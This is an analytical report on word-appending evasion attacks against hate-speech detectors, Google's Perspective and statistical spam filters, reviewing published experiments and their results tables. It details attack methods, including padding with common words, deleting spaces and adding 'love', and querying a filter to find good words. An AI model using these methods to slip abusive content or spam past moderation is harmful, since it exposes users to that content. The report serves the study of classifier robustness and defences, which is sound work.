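# Word-appending attacks on text classifiers: do classifiers judge by prevalence or by presence?

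## What does a text classifier do?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail providers use classifiers to keep spam out of inboxes, libraries use them to sort documents by subject, and social networks use them to find abusive posts. In a word-appending attack, the attacker leaves the original text unchanged and adds harmless words, usually at the end, until the classifier moves the text from the harmful class to the harmless one. A person reading the result still sees the spam or the insult, with some irrelevant words added.

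Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) showed in *All You Need is "Love"* that this works on hate speech detectors. They explained it with a claim about how text classifiers work in general, and testing that claim requires some understanding of what happens inside a classifier.

### Features, scores and thresholds

One way to build a classifier is to write the rules by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. Such rules break easily. Another way is to ask a large language model for a label. They say the most common method is supervised learning, in which people label a collection of texts with the correct classes and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its output matches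 those labels as closely as possible. The resulting classifier depends on the patterns in that collection. If "meeting" appeared mostly in legitimate mail, it will lower the spam score of later messages that contain it, including spam.

The algorithm needs numbers, so the program first turns the text into features, which are measurable properties of it. The simplest scheme is the bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, point out that "love" then has the same effect whether it is the first word of a document or the last, so words added at the end count as much as any others. Other classifiers count short sequences of characters, many of which stay the same when a word is misspelled. Neural networks usually represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers that the network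 learns. Some classifiers also use features that don't come from the wording. The spam filter SpamAssassin, for example, uses the route by which an email arrived, which adding text doesn't change.

From the features the program computes a score. In logistic regression, one of the standard methods, training gives each feature a weight w, and the score is the weighted sum of the features plus a constant b:

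z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then converts z to a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability of the class. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a short film review, with invented weights. The review contains three words from a list of positive words, weighted 2.5 each, and two from a list of negative words, weighted −5.0 each. Four lesser features, such as the number of pronouns and the logarithm of the length, also contribute to z. The total is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to 0.70, so the verdict is "positive". Adding one more word from the negative list, such as "awful", to the end of the review lowers z by almost exactly 5, to about −4.2, and the probability of "positive" falls below 2 per cent. The verdict changes to "negative", although every word of the original review is still there.

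Naive Bayes, the method behind many spam filters, calculates its weights differently but adds them up in the same way. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek write a word's weight as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. The weight is therefore positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. Class-indicative words are words that move the score towards a class because they were more common in that class in the training data.

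Neural networks are harder to interpret, because a word's effect can depend on the words around it, so it has no single weight. They still produce a score, though, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the program labels a text harmful. The textbook default is 0.5, but designers can choose another value. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter with two thresholds, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Messages scoring up to 0.15 count as legitimate, messages above 0.9 count as spam, and the filter labels everything in between "unsure". A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more ordinary mail, so a designer can nearly always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

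### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier goes through 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 0.64. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is, so a high F1 requires both high precision and high recall. The false alarm rate, which spam researchers call the false positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent.

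Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here. This classifier's accuracy is 93.5 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90 per cent.

If the senders of the harmful messages add words that make half of the 80 detections disappear, recall falls to 0.40, precision to 0.47 (40 out of 85) and F1 to 0.43. The false alarm rate stays at 5 per cent because the harmless messages are unchanged. Accuracy falls by only four points, to 89.5 per cent, so an operator watching accuracy might not notice the change.

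Some researchers report macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each class, which can make a classifier look better than it is on the class that matters. In the table above, F1 is 0.71 for that class and 0.96 for the harmless class, so the macro-average is 0.84. Comparisons between classifiers also mean little unless their thresholds are comparable, so Lowd and Meek set both of their spam filters to a false alarm rate of 10 per cent and compared how much spam each one missed. They conceded that this rate may sound excessive, and attributed part of it to users who had mislabelled their own mail.

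### Adding words, changing words, corrupting the training data

An appending attack adds words to a text, leaving the original words unchanged, to change the classifier's verdict. Spam researchers usually call this a good word attack when the added words are typical of legitimate mail. The added text is called filler. Filler can be neutral, meaning it isn't evidence for any class, or benign-indicative, meaning it is evidence for the harmless class.

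Gröndahl and colleagues distinguished appending words from two other kinds of alteration they tried. One changes the words themselves, by swapping letters or replacing letters with digits. The other changes the boundaries between words, by inserting or deleting spaces. A person can still read the result, but a classifier that works on whole words treats the altered words as unknown because it has no weights for them. Appending leaves the original words intact and adds others, so a spell-checker, which helps somewhat against typos, doesn't help against filler made of correctly spelt words. Appending does, however, rely on the reader being able to tell where the message stops and the padding begins.

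All of these are evasion attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines evasion as modifying the input to a classifier that is already trained and in use, and poisoning as interfering with the training, for instance by adding bad examples to the data. The same kind of text can be used for either, with very different results. Nelson and colleagues studied an attacker who sends emails full of ordinary dictionary words, knowing that the victim will label them as spam and retrain the filter on them. The filter then gives those words higher spam scores and starts to block legitimate mail. Controlling 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. An appending attacker doesn't change the training data and wants to get a harmful message through, whereas Nelson's attacker wants harmless messages blocked. Older writing on spam blurs the difference. Virus Bulletin's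 *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), for example, discusses Lowd and Meek's good words as poisoning, though they are evasion by NIST's definitions.

How well an appending attack works depends partly on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier has to guess which words look harmless. Lowd and Meek call this a passive attack, and Gröndahl and colleagues imitated it by drawing filler from a list of the most common English words. In Lowd and Meek's active attack, the attacker can submit texts, see the verdicts and find out by trial which words help. NIST also distinguishes systems that reveal the score from those that reveal only the final label, since an attacker who sees the score can tell whether an addition helped even when the verdict stayed the same. The attacker may also know, or correctly guess, words from the harmless class of the training data,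 a case Gröndahl and colleagues tested too. Such an attacker still knows much less than one carrying out what NIST calls a white-box attack, who knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture.

### Prevalence and presence

Whether an article is about sport or politics depends on which subject dominates. An article on a football final is still about sport if it mentions that a minister was in the stands, but it is about politics if the minister and her budget take up nine paragraphs out of ten. Sorting by topic is by far the most frequent use of text classification, according to Ross (2025), in course material from the University of Edinburgh. Library cataloguers also go by how much of a work a topic takes up. *Subject Heading*, a Syracuse University guide for cataloguers, cites a Library of Congress rule to assign headings for topics that make up 20 per cent or more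 of a work. A 200-page book with fifty pages on sailing gets a heading for sailing. If the author adds another hundred pages on something else, the book rightly loses that heading, because it is now less about sailing.

A message contains a threat if any part of it is a threat, however much other text surrounds it. A letter with one sentence threatening to hurt someone and three pages about the weather is a threatening letter, and adding a fourth page about the weather doesn't change that. *Chapter 18.00* of the jury instructions of the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, quotes a federal statute that applies the same test. The statute covers "any communication containing any threat" to kidnap or injure a person.

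Prevalence is how much of a text, by count or by weight, points to a class. Presence is whether the text contains at least one part that belongs to the class, whatever else it contains. Researchers in multiple-instance learning, where a program learns to label whole bags of items, formalized this distinction before the work on hate speech. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) describes a standard assumption under which a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive, and otherwise negative. The survey gives traffic jams as an example that this rule does not fit, since one car on a road is not a jam. *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems* (2003) had already called problems "presence-based" if one item of each required kind is enough, and "threshold-based" if they need some minimum number.

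The traffic jam also shows that prevalence can mean either a share or a quantity. Padding dilutes a share, such as the cataloguer's 20 per cent, but leaves a quantity unchanged. A photograph of ten cars still has ten cars in it if the photographer includes more trees.

The term "presence-based" is also easy to misapply to classifiers that record only whether each word occurs, not how often. Jurafsky and Martin report that ignoring frequency often improves sentiment analysis, because whether a word occurs seems to matter more there than how often it does. Such a classifier still adds up the weights of the words it finds, so fifty different harmless words can outweigh one threat. It is therefore not presence-based in the sense that matters for appending attacks. It does offer a small gain in protection, because repeating a single harmless word fifty times would no longer help the attacker.

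Gröndahl and colleagues argued that hate speech should be judged by presence. In their view, adding hateful material to an ordinary text makes it hateful, while adding ordinary material to a hateful text "may" leave it hateful. By writing "may", they conceded that some additions do change what a text means. They called the presence task detection, to distinguish it from classification, and said researchers had been using classification tools for a job that needed detection.

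From this they drew two claims. The first is that classifiers "make their decision based on prevalence instead of presence", choosing whichever class the text as a whole represents more on average. The second is that an attacker who adds enough material typical of one class can, at least in theory, push "any text classification system" into predicting that class. A single classifier whose prediction stayed the same however much filler was added would disprove the second claim. The first is harder to settle, because added words can change a classifier's prediction even if it doesn't average anything, as with the film review, where one extra word outweighed the rest.

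## What did the 2018 hate-speech experiments find?

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers and tried six attacks on each. Two of the attacks appended words to the text, and the other four changed the words or the spaces between them. Removing the spaces, one of those four, accounts for most of the effect of the "love" attack that gave the paper its name.

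Two of the seven classifiers use sequences of one to five characters and were trained on comments by Wikipedia editors, which crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or ordinary comments. One is a logistic regression and the other a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. The other five use whole words and were trained on tweets. Three share a design called CNN+GRU, in which one network detects short phrases and a second processes them in order, and they differ only in their training tweets. The fourth is an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and stores information about earlier words. The last is a logistic regression and the only classifier with three classes: hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither.

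### Ten to fifty extra words

The attack appended a random number of words, between 10 and 50, to each hateful text in the test set. In one version, the words came from the 1,000 most common in a large collection of English books, excluding stopwords such as "the" and "and". In the other, they were common words from the harmless texts in the classifier's training data. Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), a blog post by the research group, illustrates the two versions with "I hate you dog cat" and "I hate you good nice". The tweets averaged about 20 words, so the added text was usually longer than the original message. The Wikipedia comments had a median length of 42 words.

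The researchers left the harmless test texts unchanged, so any fall in the F1 score for the hateful class comes from hateful texts that the classifier no longer caught. The table shows that score before the attack, after each version of the attack, and after each version against a classifier already retrained on padded texts.

| Classifier and training data | Before | Common words | Common words, retrained | Harmless-class words | Harmless-class words, retrained |
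|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Character perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU, hateful against all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
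| LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Word regression, three classes of tweets | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

All six two-class classifiers got worse, most of them much worse. Gröndahl and colleagues published only F1 scores for these attacks, so the share of hateful tweets caught has to be estimated. If the LSTM's precision and recall were both 0.70 at the start, the fall in its F1 to 0.15 means it went from catching seven hateful tweets in ten to catching about one. If the character regression's precision and recall also started out equal, it went from catching three in four to about two in five.

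The common English words did almost as much damage as the words from the training data. Across the six two-class classifiers, they lowered F1 by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.39 for the harmless-class words. This may be the most important practical result in the table, because an attacker who knows nothing about a classifier can still look up a list of common words. It also means that common words weren't neutral filler for these classifiers.

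For the classifier with the smallest training set, about 2,400 tweets on refugees and Muslims, part of the reason may be its small vocabulary. In a separate test on offensive tweets, Gröndahl and colleagues found that over 40 per cent of the words in an average sentence were outside that vocabulary, and that unknown words made the classifier more likely to label text as harmless. Any unknown filler words would then have helped the attacker.

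Working with characters helped classifiers against misspellings and moved spaces, but not against appended words. It is less clear what did help. Design matters, because the CNN+GRU and the LSTM were trained on the same racist and sexist tweets, yet common words lowered the first's score by only 0.12 and the second's by 0.43. But the three CNN+GRU classifiers have the same design and lost very different shares of their scores. Those losses happened to be larger where hateful tweets were rarer. The classifier that kept most of its score had a dataset that was 32 per cent hateful, the next had 17 per cent, and the one that fell to 0.04 had 6 per cent. It is plausible that a classifier trained on a smaller share of hateful tweets is easier to push into labelling a text harmless, but three datasets that also differ in size and subject can't establish this.

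Gröndahl and colleagues took these results as support for the two general claims described earlier, that classifiers go by "prevalence" and that enough added material can force "any text classification system" to a given verdict. The experiment is only indirect evidence for either claim. If classifiers go by prevalence, the effect should grow steadily as filler takes up more of the text. Testing this would require scores at 10 words, 20 words and so on, for both short and long messages, but they drew the number of added words at random and reported a single score for the whole range. Pajola's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Hate Speech Detection* (2018), adds only that the limits of 10 and 50 came from "experimental tests". A low F1 also doesn't show that every text can be forced to a given verdict, since even the LSTM still caught some tweets with up to 50 added words.

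They also assumed, without testing it, that readers could tell the message from the padding. That seems safe enough for a sentence followed by a string of unconnected nouns. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2019) provides some evidence for it. Ten people rated 200 comments, half of them toxic, either in the original or with disguised words and extra text. There was no statistically significant difference in how toxic the two versions seemed.

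### The classifier that hardly moved

The three-class regression fell only from 0.50 to 0.48 and 0.45. About three quarters of the tweets in its dataset are labeled "offensive" and about a sixth "neither", so "offensive" is the main alternative to "hateful". Gröndahl and colleagues argue that ordinary words rarely indicate offensive speech and therefore don't make that class more likely. These words presumably raise the score for "neither", but that score seems to start too low for the class to be chosen.

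This explanation is reasonable, and the researchers could have tested it by appending words typical of the offensive class. If it is right, those words should have moved many hateful tweets to "offensive". They didn't report such a test, or say which class the few lost tweets went to.

One of the CNN+GRU classifiers offers a partial check, because it was trained on the same tweets with "offensive" and "neither" merged into one harmless class. Its score fell from 0.43 to 0.04 when common words were appended. With only one alternative to "hateful", any evidence against hate supports that alternative. But the two classifiers also differ in design, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the merging.

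Having three classes is a weak defence. It worked here because the attacker used the wrong filler. Once attackers switched to mild insults, it would not help a platform that removes hateful posts but leaves offensive ones up.

### Retraining on padded texts

Adversarial training means adding attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. According to Pajola, the group did this for the appending attacks by copying every training text, hateful or not, and adding to each copy 10 to 50 random words from the list that the attack used. This doubled the training data. The same filler then appeared in both classes, which made it a weaker sign that a text was harmless.

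Retraining worked well. The LSTM recovered to 0.68 and 0.69, against 0.70 before any attack, and the CNN+GRU trained on the same tweets did about as well. Among the two-class classifiers, the one trained on the merged tweets recovered least, scoring only 0.27 when harmless-class words were appended. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in that dataset, since nearly all the padded copies were harmless tweets and the added words may have stayed associated with the harmless class. They give the same reason for the three-class regression, the only classifier that retraining made worse.

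These recoveries are hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation of the attack. Their paper calls the weakness fundamental to classification, and the blog post attributes it to "the very nature of probabilistic classification". But a retrained LSTM that scores 0.69 on padded tweets is still a probabilistic classifier with the same design as before. Retraining changed the weight it gave to particular words. So at least for attacks that add 10 to 50 words, much of the weakness came from the training data, and a defender could fix it there.

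The experiment doesn't show how far that fix generalises, because the defender knew which list the attacker would use and how many words to expect. Gröndahl and colleagues didn't test a classifier retrained on common words against a different list, or against 500 words. They also didn't report how the retrained classifiers did on ordinary, unpadded texts, where one would expect them to do worse. Kurita and colleagues did measure that for BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained on a large amount of text. Training it on a mixture of padded and misspelt comments lowered its F1 on clean Wikipedia comments from 0.685 to 0.653, and on clean tweets from 0.730 to 0.685.

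In another experiment, which is in Pajola's thesis but not in the joint paper, a classifier resisted the attack without any retraining. Pajola built classifiers out of 100 small decision trees, each of which makes a few checks for which words occur in a Wikipedia comment and then votes. When each tree could make only one check, appending common words had no effect. As he allowed more checks, up to five in a row, the classifiers got better at finding personal attacks but also easier to fool. Pajola presents this as a trade-off between performance and security.

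He suggests that the more flexible classifiers generalise more, and that this flexibility also makes them vulnerable to the attack. A more specific reason may be that 100 single questions soon cover the most informative words, which in a dataset of personal attacks are mostly insults, and adding "house" and "table" to a comment doesn't change whether it contains "idiot". If so, the classifier was already close to judging by presence, and as a result it missed attacks that contained none of the words it checked for.

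### A later test with BERT

All seven classifiers date from before pre-trained language models became the usual starting point for text classification. Gröndahl and colleagues tried one early example, ULMFiT, but it scored below the older designs on the Twitter data, and they didn't attack it.

A year later, Kurita and colleagues included BERT in their tests and found a much weaker effect. Appending words alone lowered BERT's recall from 0.914 to 0.882 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.721 to 0.650 on tweets. Disguising the toxic words by scrambling or replacing letters lowered it much further, to 0.608 and 0.313. The researchers explain that disguise removes the toxic signal, while padding only dilutes it.

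The attack on BERT was also weaker, so BERT may not have solved the problem. Kurita and colleagues repeated harmless stretches of the comment at its end instead of adding words from a list. A short tweet therefore gained only a few words, which the classifier had already taken into account and which nobody had picked for being common in harmless texts. The team didn't report the effect of padding alone on the older designs they tested, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from BERT and how much from the gentler filler. Their own alternative, which fed BERT's output through an LSTM, lost more recall than BERT on the padded Wikipedia comments, falling from 0.894 to 0.810. Design may therefore play some part, although the alternative lost less recall than BERT on tweets.

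### What "love" added

The attack in the paper's title deletes all the spaces in a hateful text, then adds a space and the word "love". After the attack, the word-based classifiers all scored 0.00 or 0.01, and the two character-based ones scored 0.52 and 0.55.

This became the paper's best-known result, but it is weak evidence about appending. Deleting the spaces alone had already lowered the four neural word classifiers to 0.00 and the three-class regression to 0.01. It had also lowered the character-based classifiers from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56, and adding "love" lowered them by only another 0.02 and 0.01. A word-based classifier treats text without spaces as one unknown word, so it no longer detects the hateful words. The headline of Aalto University's news item about the work, *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for love*, emphasizes "love", but in the item Gröndahl says that removing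 spaces "was the most powerful attack".

The paper labels the scores for this attack as macro-averages, and gives four of the classifiers different starting scores from those in its main results. The label must be a mistake. The attack did not involve harmless texts, so a classifier that missed every hateful text would still do well on the harmless class, and its macro-average would be around 0.4 or higher. Pajola's thesis lists the same post-attack results as F1 scores for the hateful class, next to the starting scores from the main table, and this report does the same.

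Gröndahl and colleagues added the word because they couldn't be sure how a given classifier would treat a single unknown string. If it leaned towards "hateful", a strongly harmless word would push it back. The word proved unnecessary for all seven of their classifiers. Wunderlin (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Zurich, found that it was necessary for Perspective, Google's commercial service for scoring abusive comments. She ran 2,550 German posts through Perspective and looked at its score for attacks on people's identity. With the spaces removed, more than 1,500 posts received practically the same score, 0.702, which looks like a default for text that the system can't read. This was above her threshold of 0.65, so removing spaces mostly produced false alarms. Adding "Liebe", the German for "love", lowered the whole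 cluster to about 0.07, so the added word determined the classification, but only after the rest of the text had become unreadable to the system.

In *TSAR*, a master's project at San José State University, Khieu (2019) ran a better test of "love" as filler by leaving the spaces in, using rebuilt versions of the same classifiers. The LSTM fell from 0.70 to 0.14 and the character regression from 0.76 to 0.55. Gröndahl and colleagues had kept their attack code private for ethical reasons, so Khieu recreated the attacks by choosing whichever settings gave results closest to theirs. His results therefore can't independently confirm theirs. His test of a defence adds more. He used a program that looked for words that broke the grammar of a sentence and deleted those with a neutral or positive meaning, and with it the LSTM scored 0.68 under the same attack. The program would presumably find far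 fewer words to delete if a spammer appended whole grammatical sentences.

### Google's Perspective

Perspective gives a comment a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Gröndahl and colleagues tried the "love" attack on nine sentences that an earlier team had used to attack Perspective, such as "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron". The sentences are insults, but hardly any would count as hate speech. The attack lowered all nine scores from at least 0.88 to below 0.40, the top of the range that Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

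Pajola's thesis breaks the result down further than the paper does, and Wunderlin repeated the full attack on the same sentences in 2022. The table combines both sets of results.

| Version of the nine sentences | Lowest score | Highest score | Number below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, unaltered | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2018, common words added | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 2018, spaces removed | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1 |
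| 2018, spaces removed and "love" added | 0.15 | 0.37 | 9 |
| 2022, unaltered | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2022, spaces removed and "love" added | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

Only the second row tests appending by itself, and Perspective held up fairly well. Eight of the nine sentences still scored 0.70 or more with the common words attached. The exception was "Screw you trump supporters", which has only four words to dilute. The academic classifiers did far worse against the same kind of filler. Nine hand-picked sentences are a very small sample, but they are a reason to doubt that the LSTM's collapse was typical of the classifiers companies were using, even in 2018.

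Removing the spaces again had a larger effect than adding "love". Without spaces, six of the nine sentences scored exactly 0.51, much as Wunderlin's German posts later clustered at 0.702. Adding "love" then lowered those six scores to 0.37 or less, which made a real difference to whether the attack met its target.

Wunderlin concluded from her repetition that Perspective had become significantly more robust, since only one English sentence now fell below 0.40. That conclusion depends a good deal on the threshold chosen. She mentions that the demonstration on Perspective's website labelled a comment toxic if it scored above 0.7. By that standard, eight of the nine unaltered sentences were toxic in 2022, and none was after the attack. The average drop was 0.28, smaller than in 2018. Scores for German translations of the sentences fell by 0.37 on average and much less predictably, with one going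 from 0.87 to 0.03 and another rising by 0.01. She didn't try appending words with the spaces left in, so we can't tell from her results whether Perspective had got any better at ignoring filler.

It will soon be impossible to test Perspective. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, is shutting the service down after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. One reason Jigsaw gives is lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind now that AI has advanced.

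## What had spam filters already shown?

Spam researchers were testing added words fourteen years before the hate speech experiments. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu took one spam message, a line about removing spyware plus a link, and padded it with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. At each length they made 1,000 versions with random dictionary words and another 1,000 with words from a list of common English words, excluding a few typical of spam. These tests show the effect of increasing the padding better than the hate speech experiments do.

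Wittel and Wu tried the messages on two filters. CRM114, which uses sequences of words, caught every version. Adding common words tended to raise its spam score, perhaps because some of the random sequences resembled ones it had learned from spam. SpamBayes, the filter with an "unsure" range between its two thresholds, did much worse. The table shows how it classified each set of 1,000 messages.

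| Words added | Dictionary: spam | Dictionary: unsure | Dictionary: legitimate | Common: spam | Common: unsure | Common: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 937 | 63 | 0 | 772 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 484 | 516 | 0 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 978 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 171 | 829 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

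Appending ten words to the spam had no effect, but appending 100 common words nearly always made it pass as legitimate. Dictionary words also worked, but 400 of them were less effective than 100 common words. Adding the original spam to the training data helped the filter only a little, since 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed as legitimate. According to the 2006 review in Virus Bulletin, the attack needed only 50 common words, which is right only if "unsure" counts as getting past the filter.

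All of this rests on one message, and people who worked on SpamBayes weren't convinced by it. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on the developers' mailing list, Pitt objected that the test spam had lost almost all its headers, which record a message's route and which SpamBayes also uses as evidence. In the same thread, Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in his filter's database. Some pointed strongly to spam and few pointed more than slightly to legitimate mail, so he doubted the attack would work against his filter. Meyer (2004) repeated the experiment and found that adding 10 common words turned 858 of 1,000 messages from "spam" to "unsure". But his starting message scored only 0.93, barely above the spam threshold of 0.9, while Wittel and Wu's had scored 1.0.

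### It matters which words

Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test in 2005. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. The training set was 500,000 messages that volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. The filters used nearly 290,000 features, including many from the headers, so Pitt's objection doesn't apply here.

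Lowd and Meek compared the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters by rescaling each one's weights so that the median spam message it caught scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message 1 per cent of the way to the threshold, and adding any set of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31 per cent less spam at the same false alarm rate. But its most harmless-looking word had a weight of −0.63, enough to move the median message almost two thirds of the way to the threshold, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes.

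Lowd and Meek tried three ways of choosing words for a passive attack: random dictionary words, the most frequent words in a body of ordinary English, and words that are more frequent in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. The table gives the number of words each method would need to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Choice of words | Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
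|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | none | never | never |
| Most frequent words | Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Most frequent words | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Most frequent words | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Most frequent words | Usenet posts | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent relative to spam | Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| Frequent relative to spam | Written English | 133 | 305 |
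| Frequent relative to spam | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Frequent relative to spam | Usenet posts | 257 | 149 |

These figures are extrapolations from the typical weight of a word on each list, not counts from messages that Lowd and Meek padded and tested. Some exceed the length of the word list. They are still good enough to compare the methods, and the differences are large.

The "never" in the first row is the most informative result. The average dictionary word had a positive weight, so adding random words made the mail look more like spam. With naive Bayes, 132 of them would have raised the score by as much as the spammer needed to lower it. Lowd and Meek attribute this to spammers already adding random words to their messages, which made an unusual word more likely to come from spam than from legitimate mail.

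A year or two earlier, adding random words had seemed useless. Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* had popularized Bayesian filters, discussed early attempts to beat them in *So Far, So Good* (2003). He observed that most random words had never occurred in his mail and so got a roughly neutral score. Long extracts from books and news articles failed for a similar reason, since they resembled neither spam nor his email. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, tried random words on it in 2004, and according to Virus Bulletin only 0.04 per cent of the padded spam got through.

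Wittel and Wu did get spam past SpamBayes by adding dictionary words, so the effect varied between filters. They thought the training data or the scoring method might explain the difference. Either way, a word's effect depends on the mail the filter learned from, including the tricks other spammers had already tried, so an attacker can't look it up.

Lowd and Meek's filters weighed the evidence that a message was spam against the evidence that it was legitimate, so adding more words helped a spammer only if those words were evidence of legitimate mail. A thousand random words would on average have been worse for the spammer than a hundred. The filters therefore didn't judge by prevalence, since any unsuspicious words would then have helped by lowering the proportion of suspicious ones.

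Words chosen only for being common were weak evidence that a message was legitimate, because spam uses them too. Getting spam past a filter usually took about a thousand or more of them, enough to turn a short advertisement into several pages. In the hate speech experiments, 10 to 50 common words were often enough. One possible reason for the difference is that the spam in Lowd and Meek's training data already contained a lot of padding, whereas nobody had been padding hateful tweets, so the hate speech classifiers could still treat an ordinary noun as a sign of a harmless text. This is only a guess, since the messages and thresholds also differed, but it fits what happened when Gröndahl and colleagues retrained their classifiers on padded texts.

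Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked far better. At best, adding 112 of these words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 got half past the maximum entropy filter. But the spammer would have to know which source of English to use. News articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and the reverse was true of the Usenet posts.

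### Finding the words by trial

Lowd and Meek's active attack, which relies on test messages, starts with a message that the filter accepts and a spam message that it blocks. The attacker changes the accepted message one word at a time, first removing words that aren't in the spam and then adding words that are, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, but the filter accepts one and blocks the other, so both are probably close to the threshold.

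The attacker now uses the version that the filter only just blocks to test words, adding one candidate word to it and submitting it again. If the verdict changes to "legitimate", the word must have lowered the score, so the attacker adds it to the list of good words. The attacker learns which words have negative weights from the filter's yes-or-no answers alone.

This finds good words but not necessarily the best ones. To rank them, Lowd and Meek added each good word to the same message along with a spam-indicative word. If the filter accepts the result, the good word more than cancels out the bad one. Repeating this with other bad words gradually separates the stronger good words from the weaker ones.

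| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Active, any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Active, best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Adding nine words got half of the blocked spam past the more accurate of the two filters. This filter gives a few words very large weights. Those words are hard to guess, so it did slightly better than naive Bayes against the best passive attack, but they are very useful to an attacker who can search for them. Lowd and Meek also trained a version with smaller weights. Attacks on it needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and they expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail. Both filters became more vulnerable when Lowd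 and Meek briefly tried blocking 5 per cent of legitimate mail instead of 10, presumably because the higher threshold meant that a spam message's score didn't have to fall as far to get through.

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for someone who wanted to get 10 million emails through, and that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The size of the target also explains why Graham was less worried than they were. In a 2002 remark that Virus Bulletin quotes, he argued that spammers would need "especially innocent words", such as the names of a person's friends and terms from their work, which differ for every recipient. That is a good argument when each person trains a filter on their own mail. But Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users, because each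 volunteer had labelled too few messages for a personal one, and a list of words that gets spam past a shared filter works for every user of that filter.

Virus Bulletin's review seems too optimistic in calling active attacks trivial to prevent for a service like Hotmail. The review's reason is that a mail system can stop sending error reports and stop loading the remote images that tell a spammer someone has opened a message. But an attacker can still open a Hotmail account, send messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox.

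### Retraining, and what it costs

Lowd and Meek found only one defence that worked, retraining the filter often. They considered detecting lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the good words in plausible paragraphs. They also considered making the filter's answers unreliable, but a spammer could send each test message several times.

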